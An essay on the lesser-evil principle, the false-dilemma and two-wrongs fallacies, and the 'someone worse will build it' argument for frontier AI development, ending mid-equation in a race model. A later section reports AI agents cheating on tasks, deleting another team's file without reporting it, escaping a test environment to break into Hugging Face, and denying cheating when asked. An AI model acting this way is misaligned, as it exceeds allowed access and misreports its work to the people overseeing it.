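# The lesser-evil principle and the lesser-of-two-evils fallacy in AI strategy

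## The principle of choosing the lesser evil

The lesser-evil principle is that when all available options are bad, one should choose the least bad. It underlies a common defence of the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general AI models at a given time). The argument is that the technology is dangerous, but someone worse will build it if a careful company holds back, so the careful company does less harm by going ahead.

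The principle is far older than computing, and its simplest form is hard to reject. Suppose an agent must take exactly one of the options a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, all of which are bad, and let b(a) measure how bad option a is. The agent should take the option with the smallest b(a). The principle does not make that option good or excuse a harm the agent could have avoided.

The rule gives guidance only when three conditions hold. First, the agent must consider every option it really has. If one is missing, the least bad of the others may still be worse than the missing one. This is the weakness of a false dilemma, an argument that treats two options as the only ones when at least one other is available. Second, the agent must be able to compare the evils. That is easy when one course kills six people and the other kills those six and forty more, but much harder when the choice is between a certain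 betrayal and a small chance of catastrophe. Third, the agent must count refusing to choose as an option and judge it by its consequences, although people who invoke the principle tend to assume that refusal is a dereliction of duty and their opponents tend to assume that it is innocent.

The standard example comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Odysseus has to sail through a strait between Scylla, a monster who will snatch six of his men, and Charybdis, a whirlpool that would swallow the ship with everyone aboard. The sorceress Circe advises him to keep to Scylla's side. He asks whether he could avoid the whirlpool and fight off the monster as well, and she answers that nobody can fight Scylla. He follows her course and loses six men. The case meets the conditions about as well as any case can, because Odysseus has looked for a way out, the losses are of the same kind and one is plainly larger,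 and refusing to steer would leave his crew to the current.

Aristotle reasons in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that "the lesser evil is rather to be chosen than the greater" (translation quoted in Molloy, 2009, *Aristotle, Epicurus, Morgenthau and the Political Ethics of the Lesser Evil*). Since whatever is worthy of choice is good, the lesser evil counts as a good, but only in comparison with the greater one. Elsewhere he distinguishes things that are good in themselves from things like just punishment, which are good only because a city cannot do without them. He adds that a good man may make the best of poverty or disease, but that happiness requires the opposite conditions.

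Proposition 65 in Part IV of Spinoza's *Ethics* (1677) holds that reason leads us to follow the greater of two goods and the lesser of two evils. His proof is that we call things good or evil by comparing them, so a good that keeps us from a greater good is really an evil, and by the same reasoning a lesser evil is really a good. The next proposition adds that reason prefers a lesser evil now to a greater evil later. Much of the trouble with the principle comes from this extension to future evils, because the agent has to predict the greater evil, whereas Odysseus had a reliable witness to it.

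### Whether the chooser stays responsible

A person who rightly chooses the lesser evil may still have something to answer for, though only a little on Molloy's reading of Aristotle. On this reading, we blame people for a bad act only if they could have done something better, so a person who must choose between two evils is to blame only if they choose the greater.

The political theorist Hannah Arendt thought this sort of comfort was dangerous. Her essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964, reprinted in *The Montréal Review* in 2023) grew out of the dispute over her report on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Nazi deportations of Jews. After the war, Germans who had served the regime argued that they had stayed in their posts to prevent worse, and that those who withdrew had cared only for their own souls. Arendt answered that "those who choose the lesser evil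 forget very quickly that they chose evil".

The forgetting matters because such choices come in series. Arendt's example is the sequence of anti-Jewish measures that preceded the extermination. People accepted each measure because they thought refusing to cooperate would make things worse, until nothing worse could happen. She held that the regime used this reasoning deliberately, to accustom officials and the public to evil as such. Strictly, the example does not refute the principle, because an official who weighed today's decree only against a harsher one tomorrow made the wrong comparison. He should have compared the whole course of cooperation with withdrawing from it. But the example is strong evidence that applying the principle one step at a time can lead people to take part in crimes they don't fully support, since Arendt believed that very few of those involved wholeheartedly agreed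 with the later crimes.

She conceded that staying inside might have made political sense if insiders had overthrown Hitler, or even tried to, in the very early stages, because a totalitarian regime falls only to a coup or to defeat in war. But the people who used the argument were usually civil servants whose expert knowledge kept the government running, not conspirators.

The opposing view is that politics would not exist without choices between greater and lesser evils. This reply to Arendt is attributed to Seyla Benhabib, the editor of *Politics in Dark Times* (2010), but it is probably George Kateb's, because the page usually cited falls within his chapter, *Existential Values in Arendt's Treatment of Evil and Morality*. Hans Morgenthau, a theorist of international relations, had worked out a fuller version before Arendt wrote. As Molloy presents him, Morgenthau believed that the lust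 for power runs through all political life and that every political act does some party an injustice. He thought the best a statesman can do is use prudence to judge the consequences and choose the action that violates morality least.

Morgenthau still called the lesser evil an evil, and he refused to let expediency decide every question. He held that mass killing in peacetime was forbidden whatever the national advantage, and he saw the Nazi extermination camps as the result of power politics without moral limits. He would therefore not have let a statesman even consider Arendt's worst case. The two positions are more compatible than their slogans suggest, because even if politics does force people to choose a lesser evil, they have no reason to forget that they chose an evil.

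### When someone else would do the harm anyway

The defendants in the postwar trials also argued that if they had not done it, somebody else could and would have. This is a replacement claim, which holds that if one agent refuses to do something, another will do it instead. Arendt accepted it as a description of bureaucracy, in which every cog must be expendable. But she denied that it answers the question a court asks a person, which is why he became a cog or remained one.

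The plea that someone else would do it anyway is much more respectable outside the courtroom. Tony Blair used it in July 2002 to defend the British arms industry, saying that if Britain stopped supplying arms, someone else would supply them. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* objects that even a theory that judges acts by their consequences cannot allow this, because an act with bad consequences is wrong whoever else might have done it. But such theories compare an act with what would happen without it. If the same weapons would reach the same buyers either way, supplying them is no worse than refusing, and if the substitute supplier would do more harm, supplying them is better.

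Bernard Williams illustrates this result with a story in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, jobs are scarce, and his wife's work to support the family is putting a damaging strain on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such research. The older man is not keen on it either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George declines, the job will certainly go to a contemporary with no scruples who would push the research along more zealously. The older chemist approached George partly because he is alarmed about this rival.

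Under utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most overall well-being, George should take the job, and on Williams's account utilitarians would find this obvious. Williams thought this answer was wrong and traced the error to what he called negative responsibility. On the utilitarian view, if I refrain from acting when I know that this will lead to a worse outcome, I am as responsible for that outcome as if I had brought it about myself, even if it depends on another person's decision. Williams thought the other person's decision matters a great deal, because a person is responsible for his own acts in a way that he is not responsible for anyone else's.

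In Williams's companion story, Jim, a botanist travelling in South America, comes across soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim declines, a soldier named Pedro will kill all twenty. Williams granted that the deaths would follow from Jim's refusal, but argued that Jim would not have made Pedro shoot, and that the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative".

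A pure count of outcomes also leaves out George's relation to his own life. Opposition to chemical warfare may be one of the commitments around which he has built it, but the utilitarian sum treats that commitment as one satisfaction among many, which someone else's plans can outweigh. Oddly, this means that the more eager the rival is, the stronger George's duty to join the laboratory he abhors. Williams called this demand an attack on George's integrity, in the literal sense that it cuts him off from the convictions his actions come from. Adding George's distress to the calculation does not solve the problem. If taking the job is best, then on the utilitarian view the distress is irrational and deserves little weight, perhaps none. And George is reluctant because he thinks the work is wrong, not because he expects to feel bad about doing it.

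Williams thought Jim should probably shoot, so he did not treat integrity as overriding every other consideration. He left open why the distinction between one's own acts and other people's has less force in Jim's case than in George's. One reason he suggested is that the people at risk are actual and standing in front of Jim. He also conceded that such examples can arbitrarily restrict the alternatives, and that George's was more open to this complaint. George's case may therefore fail the condition that the list of options be complete.

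Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) discusses a scientist much like George, who admits that his country would do better not to develop chemical and biological weapons but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he does not. Glover points out that a hired killer or gas-chamber attendant could use the same argument, since there will always be another applicant for the job. Most people will not take the argument seriously in those cases, but anyone who judges acts by their consequences finds it hard to say what is wrong with it.

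"What if everyone did that?" is not an adequate answer. Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, replied that the answer depends on how one describes "that". The full description is that the scientist is taking a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take. If everyone in that position did the same, the laboratories would employ no more people than before.

He put more trust in side effects. A scientist who turns the job down can look for useful research, whereas a rival who fails to get it may well not choose his next project for its usefulness. Taking the job lends the field some standing among colleagues. Refusing it on principle does a little to discredit the field, and leaves the scientist free to campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. A rival who missed out on the job would achieve none of this, since he would only complain about the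 lack of jobs. Taking the job can also harm the scientist himself. If he accepts it planning to work as slowly as he can without losing it, which is roughly what the older chemist hopes George will do, he commits himself to continuous deception. Such deception is difficult to confine to one part of a life, and the self-disgust that may follow can wear away the self-respect that decent conduct needs.

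Glover paid special attention to spirals, side effects in which the number of people who act in a certain way influences others, whose behaviour influences others again. A small party that loses votes looks hopeless and loses more; a currency that people stop buying loses the confidence of the remaining buyers. Glover argued that an imperceptible share of a real harm counts as a fraction of it, not as zero. The same holds for a share in starting or stopping a spiral, even one as slight as one vote in eight million. He illustrated the argument with a fable in which a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. Next time, troubled by conscience, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit now does any villager a noticeable harm, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover's examples of spirals are voters and currencies, but a run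 of refusals among scientists could work in the same way if each made the next one easier. He admitted, however, that we can rarely tell where a spiral begins or how fast it will develop.

None of this guarantees that the scientist should refuse. If he has no influence among his colleagues, a large family and hardly any chance of other work, the side effects may favour acceptance. Many people then appeal to integrity, which Glover discussed as the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's line that the lie may come into the world, but not through me. Glover thought that someone who follows this principle when the consequences favour breaking it keeps his own hands clean while other people probably suffer for it. He also objected that the principle depends on a disputed distinction between acts and omissions, since it makes it far worse for Jim to shoot a captive than to refuse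 knowing that a soldier will shoot the same man. Setting aside a moral feeling does not destroy a person's integrity either. Someone who recoils from experiments on animals may consider what medicine gains from them and decide that the first reaction was excessive.

If Jim said that he simply could not bring himself to shoot, Glover would think an admirable trait had too strong a hold on him, but he would lose that admiration if Jim said he had read an interesting article by Bernard Williams and meant to preserve his integrity at the cost of nineteen lives. The joke is slightly unfair, because Williams also thought that Jim should probably shoot. Glover argued from Jim's case and not from George's, where no one faces execution and the benefit of George's accepting the job is that he would invent less than a more zealous chemist. In a case like George's, the two philosophers may often agree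 that he should refuse, Glover because of the side effects and Williams because of George's commitment.

They disagree about cases where no side effects count against the act. Glover concluded that in these cases one should accept the argument and act on it, and sometimes avoid making this public. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, had put a similar thought late in *The Methods of Ethics*, on page 490, and Glover followed his example by leaving it to the end of the paper.

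## The fallacy of treating two options as the only ones

The lesser-evil principle gives bad advice when the best option is missing from the list, as it often is in a false dilemma. The American philosopher Howard Kahane did much to bring this fallacy into the classroom with his textbook *Logic and Contemporary Rhetoric*, first published in 1971. According to *Rigor and Reality*, the book began when Kahane's students asked how logic could help them judge the florid speeches of Spiro Agnew, vice president under Richard Nixon. Kahane decided that formal logic offered little help and wrote about fallacies instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* counts the book as an early example of teaching from newspapers, advertisements and political campaigns rather than stock arguments about Socrates being mortal.

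For Kahane, an argument can fail through a dubious premise, bad reasoning or the suppression of relevant evidence. *Logical Fallacies, Dialectical Transgressions, Rhetorical Sins, And Other Failures Of Rationality* (2002) points out that a false dilemma fails in two of these ways. The claim that the world is black and white is dubious, and anyone who makes it suppresses the greys.

The name "lesser-of-two-evils fallacy" does not seem to be Kahane's. The eleventh edition of *Logic and Contemporary Rhetoric* (Cavender and Kahane, 2009) has sections called "False Dilemma and the Either-Or Fallacy" and "Two Wrongs Make a Right", but none on the lesser of two evils. Both sections are relevant because a person who commits the lesser-of-two-evils fallacy offers too few options and often also excuses a wrong by pointing to a worse one.

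### Two argument forms

A dilemma, in the logician's sense, has four lines:

1. P or Q.
2. If P, then R.
3. If Q, then S.
4. So R or S.

*False Dilemmas and Excluded Possibilities* quotes an example from Kahane and Cavender, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Our fellow citizens are either good or bad.
2. If they are good, we don't need laws to deter crime.
3. If they are bad, such laws won't work.
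4. So laws to deter crime are either needless or useless.

This argument that criminal law is pointless contains a mistake however line 1 is read. If line 1 means that all citizens are good or all of them are bad, it is false of any real country, which has some of each and many people in between. Changing it to "either all our fellow citizens are good or some are not" makes it true, but line 3 must then become "if some citizens are not good, laws to deter crime won't work". There is little reason to believe that, since the threat of punishment might stop exactly the people who would otherwise offend.

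The either-or form, which logicians call a disjunctive syllogism, is shorter:

1. P or Q.
2. Not P.
3. So Q.

Tomić (2021) says in *The Distinction Between False Dilemma and False Disjunctive Syllogism* that Cavender and Kahane mention the either-or fallacy only briefly and call it a rhetorical device. In *Something Called the 'False Dilemma Fallacy' (FDF)*, Conces and Walters (2023) discuss a fuller example from a textbook by Jerry Cederblom and David Paulsen. The example argues that either we legalise drugs or we keep building prisons and filling them with drug offenders, and that we should legalise drugs because we should not keep doing that. Cederblom and Paulsen reply that courts could impose fines or community service.

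The lesser-of-two-evils fallacy usually has the either-or form, with "P is worse" in place of "not P". The principle recommends whichever of the agent's available options has the lowest badness, b(a). A speaker who mentions only two of them recommends the less bad of the two, even if another option is better. Suppose the two mentioned options score 10 and 6, and an unmentioned one scores 2. The speaker is right that 6 is better than 10, but the advice is still bad. If the unmentioned option scores 8 instead, leaving it out does no harm. So a critic who complains of a false dilemma should show that the missing option is better than the recommended one.

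### How a valid argument can be a fallacy

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Both forms above are valid, whatever statements replace the letters. Fallacy Files' *The Black-or-White Fallacy* places the error in the first premise and attributes it to confusing contraries with contradictories. "It is hot today" and "it is not hot today" are contradictories, so exactly one of them is true. "It is hot today" and "it is cold today" are contraries, and on a mild day both are false. An either-or premise can therefore be false if its options are contraries, but not if they are contradictories. The phrase "the alternative" is often a sign of the confusion. In Fallacy Files' example, someone defends superstition by claiming that the alternative is fatalism, when people can also act on the things they control and leave the rest alone.

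Conces and Walters are not satisfied with explaining the fallacy as a false first premise. An "or" statement is normally true if at least one of its parts is true, even when there is a third possibility. Their example is an argument that Sweden and Finland could either stay vulnerable to Russia or join NATO, and cannot stay vulnerable, so they could join NATO. The argument omits a third option, which is to add a mutual-defence clause to the two countries' own 2014 defence plan. As given, the argument is valid, because ruling out one of two options leaves the other. What Conces and Walters call the real argument includes the third option, and it is invalid because ruling out vulnerability still leaves the mutual-defence pact as an alternative to NATO. They conclude that a false dilemma is also a formal fallacy, an error in the structure of an argument.

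Tomić (2024), in *Is False Dilemma Really a Formal Fallacy?*, replied that the longer argument is a different argument. Nothing in the original states or implies B, and the original remains valid after somebody thinks of B. Tomić also argued that, by this method, any argument could turn out to be a formal fallacy. For example, the argument "if C or D, then K; C or D; so K" is valid. If we add a further possibility, N, to the second premise, K no longer follows, because N might be the only one that is true.

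Tomić seems right to me about the label, since a formal fallacy should be visible in the argument as someone actually gave it. But Conces and Walters have a point that if one of the two listed options comes about, the bare "or" statement was true even though the list was incomplete. The false claim is the further one that no other course is open, which speakers usually imply rather than state. The dispute changes little for a person who has to choose. A truth table can't show that a Nordic defence pact is possible, and Conces and Walters concede that the value of their method does not lie in helping students spot false dilemmas.

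### Two ways to reply

Real dilemmas have the same form as false ones, so a critic has to examine the content. One reply is to find another option, which logicians call going between the horns. Palomar College's *False Dilemma* requires this option to have no undesirable consequences, but a critic of a lesser-evil argument only needs one that is less bad than the recommended option. The new option may also combine the two on offer. In Tomić's 2021 example, a country could keep immigration at its present level or help refugees close to the conflict they fled. If it helps refugees there, it would be a mistake to infer that it will not keep immigration at that level, because it can do both.

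The other reply is to grasp one of the horns, which means denying that one of the options is as bad as the speaker claims. In the argument about crime, a critic could grant that citizens are either good or bad but argue that bad ones can be deterred.

One can also reply to a dilemma without disputing its premises. Tomić describes a dilemma for schools that want to teach either emotional literacy or virtue in every programme. Teaching emotional literacy would cost much more money, and teaching virtue would require extensive changes to the programmes. Both claims may be true, but teaching emotional literacy might also reduce suffering, and teaching virtue might reduce aggression. With these effects included, the schools may have good reason to go ahead. The person who posed the dilemma named the options correctly but got b(a) wrong by counting only the drawbacks.

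### When there really are only two options

In the second round of the 2002 French presidential election, Jacques Chirac faced Jean-Marie Le Pen, the leader of the far-right National Front. Graffiti in Paris told people to vote for the crook, not the fascist, and Chirac won with 82% of the vote. The slogan was a lesser-evil argument but not a fallacy, because under the rules one of the two men was going to be president, even if a voter wanted an honest moderate instead.

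Voters could also stay at home or spoil their ballots, so each had more than two options even though only Chirac or Le Pen could win. Abstaining could only shift the odds slightly between the two candidates, and a voter who cared about the result had to judge abstaining by that effect.

A third option refutes a dilemma only if the agent can take it in time and would do less harm by taking it. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz named the opposite mistake the nirvana fallacy, which is rejecting a real option because it falls short of an unattainable ideal. Palomar College's *False Dichotomy / Black & White Thinking* gives the example of a person who won't donate to the Red Cross because one contribution will not end world hunger. That person has also reduced the choice to two options, a complete solution or nothing.

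Sometimes only two options remain because of what people did earlier. French voters who face two candidates in a runoff had a long list to choose from in the first round, two weeks before. Someone who helped narrow the options may be right to pick the lesser evil from those that remain, but the lack of alternatives now doesn't excuse their part in removing them.

### Two wrongs

The other fallacy Kahane describes is that two wrongs make a right. He thought politicians commit it almost automatically when they reason that if the other side does something wrong, "then it's all right if we do it also". One of his examples is Senator Robert Dole, then chairman of the Republican National Committee. When critics accused Nixon's administration of favouring the company ITT in an antitrust suit in return for a campaign donation, Dole called a news conference about improper business money at the Democrats'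 convention. Even if he was right about the Democrats, this didn't show that Nixon's administration was innocent.

Kahane allowed exceptions. Wertz (2000) reports in *The Origin of the Justification of the Two Wrongs Argument* that Kahane accepted, in another of his textbooks, that we may sometimes "fight fire with fire" and that soldiers may kill enemy soldiers in a justified war. He did not think the enemy's atrocities excused our own. Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair were stricter. They held in *Logical Self-Defense* (1977) that a wrong act cannot become right no matter how many times people repeat it.

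Leo Groarke, in *When Two Wrongs Make A Right* (1982), objected that people justify many acceptable acts in just this way. It is usually wrong to lie, but not to a man who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Self-defence and punishment also involve doing to someone what would be wrong if that person had done nothing. Civil disobedience breaks the law to protest against an injustice. Groarke concluded that a two-wrongs argument, which defends an act normally held wrong by pointing to another wrong, is a fallacy only when it fails certain conditions. He set two in 1982, and in *Good Reasoning Matters!* (1997) he, Christopher Tindale and Linda Fisher expanded them to three:

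1. The act responds to another wrong and tries to cancel or reduce its unjust effects.
2. The act is less wrong than the injustice it tries to cancel or reduce.
3. There is no morally better way to respond.

Most appeals to what everyone else does fail because the act being defended is not a response to the wrongs cited. When Canadian members of parliament asked the visiting Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin about his country's treatment of Jews and Ukrainians, he mentioned black people in the United States and the Irish in the United Kingdom. Soviet discrimination did nothing to help either group. By contrast, Groarke thought that a country that imposes tariffs because others do might have a case, and such tariffs may at least protect its producers from the effects of foreign tariffs.

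Comparing the wrongs is harder, and people's answers depend on their moral theory. Wertz discusses an elderly man who killed his wife of 58 years because she was dying slowly and in great pain. He argued that her suffering was the greater wrong, and some juries have sympathised in such cases. A person who believes that killing one's wife is always wrong will not accept the comparison, and Wertz suspects that the idea of a good two-wrongs argument comes from utilitarianism. Groarke deliberately left the question of which acts are preferable to moral philosophy, so his tests can expose a gap in an argument without settling whether the act was right.

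People most easily forget to look for a better response. Groarke's example is a defence of Indigenous protesters who had occupied a 14-acre park in Kenora, Ontario. Their defender asked why 14 acres should matter when Europeans had robbed native people of two continents. The occupation responded to an injustice and was plainly the smaller wrong, but the defender had not shown that the protesters lacked a better way to achieve their aim. Groarke thought further details might have repaired the argument.

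A false dilemma makes this gap hard to see. If the only options considered are to commit the smaller wrong or to let the greater one stand, showing that the act is the smaller wrong also shows that none of the options considered is better. Once a missing option is restored, the question of whether there is a better response needs a separate answer. George, the chemist in Williams's story, could defend taking the weapons job on the grounds that he would slow the research down and that slow research is less bad than fast. He would still have to show that no other option, such as refusing the job and campaigning against the laboratory, would be better. A company that builds a dangerous technology because someone worse would otherwise build it must also show that it has no better option, and whether it can do so depends on what else it could do.

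## The claim that someone worse will build it

The builder's argument, that we should build it because someone worse otherwise will, has four premises:

1. Someone will build the technology whether or not we do.
2. The others who would build it are more dangerous than we are.
3. Our joining them does not add more danger than it removes.
4. Our only choice is to build or to stand aside.

The older chemist in George's story relied on the first two. The third hardly arises for George, because one chemist taking a job doesn't make rival laboratories work faster, though a new AI company may well have that effect on its rivals. The fourth may be a false dilemma.

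### Who has argued this way

Sam Altman made a version of the argument before OpenAI existed. On 25 May 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", whose technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit. He did not explain why Google would be a worse developer than his own project. The email came out in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* and in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

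Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and their case rests partly on different grounds. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety researchers need frontier models to work on, because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety methods work only on large models. If that is right, a careful firm can do good even if it never leads, because others can use what it learns. Anthropic admitted a trade-off, since safety-minded research could itself speed up the release of dangerous technology. A passage that kouteiheika, a commenter on Hacker News, attributes to Anthropic is closer to the builder's argument. It calls the company's strategy a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier.

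The argument became more important in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The new version dropped that commitment. The main reason given was that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Shapero (2026) quoted this reason in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, and it remains in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

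Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) gave as reasons that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the highest security standards alone. Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and reckless ones pull ahead, "has not yet arisen".

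Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and its own precautions fall short of theirs. It makes no firm promise for the situation the builder's argument is about, in which dangerous rivals are close behind, though it says it would strongly consider pausing then too.

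Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the wider strategy in October 2026. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin had listed things that were hard to reconcile with the company's warnings, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place". In a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled some of these things better, but stood by his "race to the top". He argued that Anthropic can "raise the bar for the entire industry" by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that it has far more influence by working at the frontier. As evidence of good faith, he cited actions that lost the company money or political favour, such as its support for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI safety, and its strict safeguards against biological weapons.

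Countries, like companies, can use the argument. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party because authoritarian governments could use AI to repress their citizens on a new scale.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is r if a rival leads and c if the careful firm leads. The careful firm leads with probability p if it enters. Its entry also has a race effect, the added danger that arises when one more competitor makes the others hurry or cut precautions. Call the increase in the rivals' risk a. Then the risk if the firm builds is

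pc + (1 − p)(r + a)

and the risk if it stands aside is r. Let r be 20%, c 10% and p 0.3. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. With no race effect, building lowers the risk from 20% to 17%. Other assumptions change the answer:

| Assumption | Risk if the firm builds | Risk if it stands aside |
|---|---|---|
| Entry adds 2 points to rivals' risk | 18.4% | 20% |
| Entry adds 5 points | 20.5% | 20% |
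| Entry adds 2 points, but if the firm stands aside there is a 10% chance that nobody builds | 18.4% | 18% |
| Entry adds 2 points, and the firm is really no safer than its rivals | 21.4% | 20% |
| Entry makes rivals safer by 2 points | 15.6% | 20% |

If someone is certain to build, the break-even race effect is about 4.3 points. More generally, let q be the chance that nobody builds if the firm stands aside. Building is then better only if

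p(r − c) > (1 − p)a + qr.

The left side is the benefit of having a safer firm in front, weighted by the chance that it gets there. The right side is the harm done by racing plus the lost chance that nobody would have built the technology. With these numbers the left side is only 3 points, because the careful firm usually fails to lead. A value of q above 15% would make building the worse choice even if there were no race effect. The calculation leaves out the benefits of AI, and someone who expects them to be large will be less concerned about losing the chance that nobody builds it.

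### Whether someone else will build it

In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Ben Kuhn warns against defending a job in an unethical industry by claiming that someone else would take it anyway. He points out that many firms don't have a fixed number of posts. He says the trading firm Jane Street hires as many qualified people as it can find, so a new hire adds to its staff rather than taking someone else's place.

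Even in an ordinary labour market, replacement is only partial. In the textbook model, one extra applicant raises employment by e_d/(e_s + e_d) of a worker, where e_d and e_s measure how strongly firms' demand for workers and people's willingness to work respond to pay. If the two respond equally, employment rises by half a worker. Kuhn adds that hiring is so opaque that outsiders can seldom tell what would have happened otherwise.

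Two commenters took intermediate positions. One, who signs as Paul, replied that a firm that hires everyone above a certain standard will raise that standard as more people enter the field, so newcomers do eventually displace others. Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that extra demand for one job creates between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job. He agreed with Kuhn that an employee cannot treat the direct effect of their work as negligible.

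This is a serious objection for a researcher deciding whether to join an AI company. Good researchers are scarce, and a company that wants every one it can get will do less without them. The objection is weaker for a company deciding whether to continue. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several Chinese developers all have models at or near the frontier, so if one of them closed, the rest would carry on. The first premise is close to certain if it means only that somebody will eventually build more powerful AI. But that isn't enough to support the builder's argument, because standing aside could still delay the technology and give safety researchers more time. Some of the departing company's customers and money would go to its rivals, but probably not all.

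The premise is also truer now than it was in 2015, partly because people acted on it by founding new companies, each of which gave the others another competitor to cite. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI so that Google would not be first, and former OpenAI employees then founded Anthropic.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project in 1944 because he feared a German atomic bomb. He hoped that an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using one, as he explained in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985). Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up their project, and he resigned. Most of his colleagues stayed. Rotblat thought the most common reason was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers.

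Rotblat's departure did not stop the bomb, so the replacement claim was true in his case. But he kept checking whether the German threat still existed. When it disappeared, colleagues who had joined for the same reason found new reasons to stay, and the United States used the bomb on Japan, which had never been the feared rival. Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a clear lead is similar to Rotblat's commitment in that it depends on the position of rivals. However, a clear lead is hard to get in a close race, and Anthropic itself judges whether it has one.

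### Whether the others are more dangerous

There is now some evidence that developers differ in how well their models behave. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The tracker and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) give these rates:

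| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates, so it matters who builds the leading system, at least for cheating. But the ranking is awkward for Anthropic, whose models cheated about five times as often as OpenAI's best. Google's models also differ more from each other than its best model does from OpenAI's or Anthropic's, which makes it hard to give a whole company a single score.

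Cheating on everyday tasks is also a poor proxy for r and c, the risks of catastrophe. OpenAI had the best score in December, but in July 2026 its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to InternetUA. The same month, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

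Some critics think the differences between companies are real but too small to matter. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), accuses observers of grading Anthropic on a curve. Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe anyone could use modern methods to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, without causing a catastrophe. In the calculation, this makes c almost equal to r, so putting the careful firm in front gains almost nothing. A reader who finds them too pessimistic can still accept that the gain depends on how much the careful firm would reduce the risk, and that being the safest firm doesn't guarantee a large reduction.

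Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026). Few people have seen both companies from the inside, but his statement gives little evidence about which is worse.

Every company can also assert the second premise about itself. Altman wanted someone other than Google to be first. Musk, who received that email, now controls the company that makes Grok. Anthropic's case depends on distrust of other developers, including OpenAI. At most one company can be the safest, so if several enter because each believes it is the safest, most of them are mistaken and still add to the race. A company that wants others to accept its claim should be able to cite evidence it did not produce itself and say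 what result would change its mind.

### Whether joining adds more danger than it removes

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the race effect in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

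Consider the simplest case, in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A little more safety helps a team only if it wins, which happens one time in n. It also makes the team more likely to lose, which matters more the more it dislikes its rivals. The two effects balance when

s = μ/(ne),

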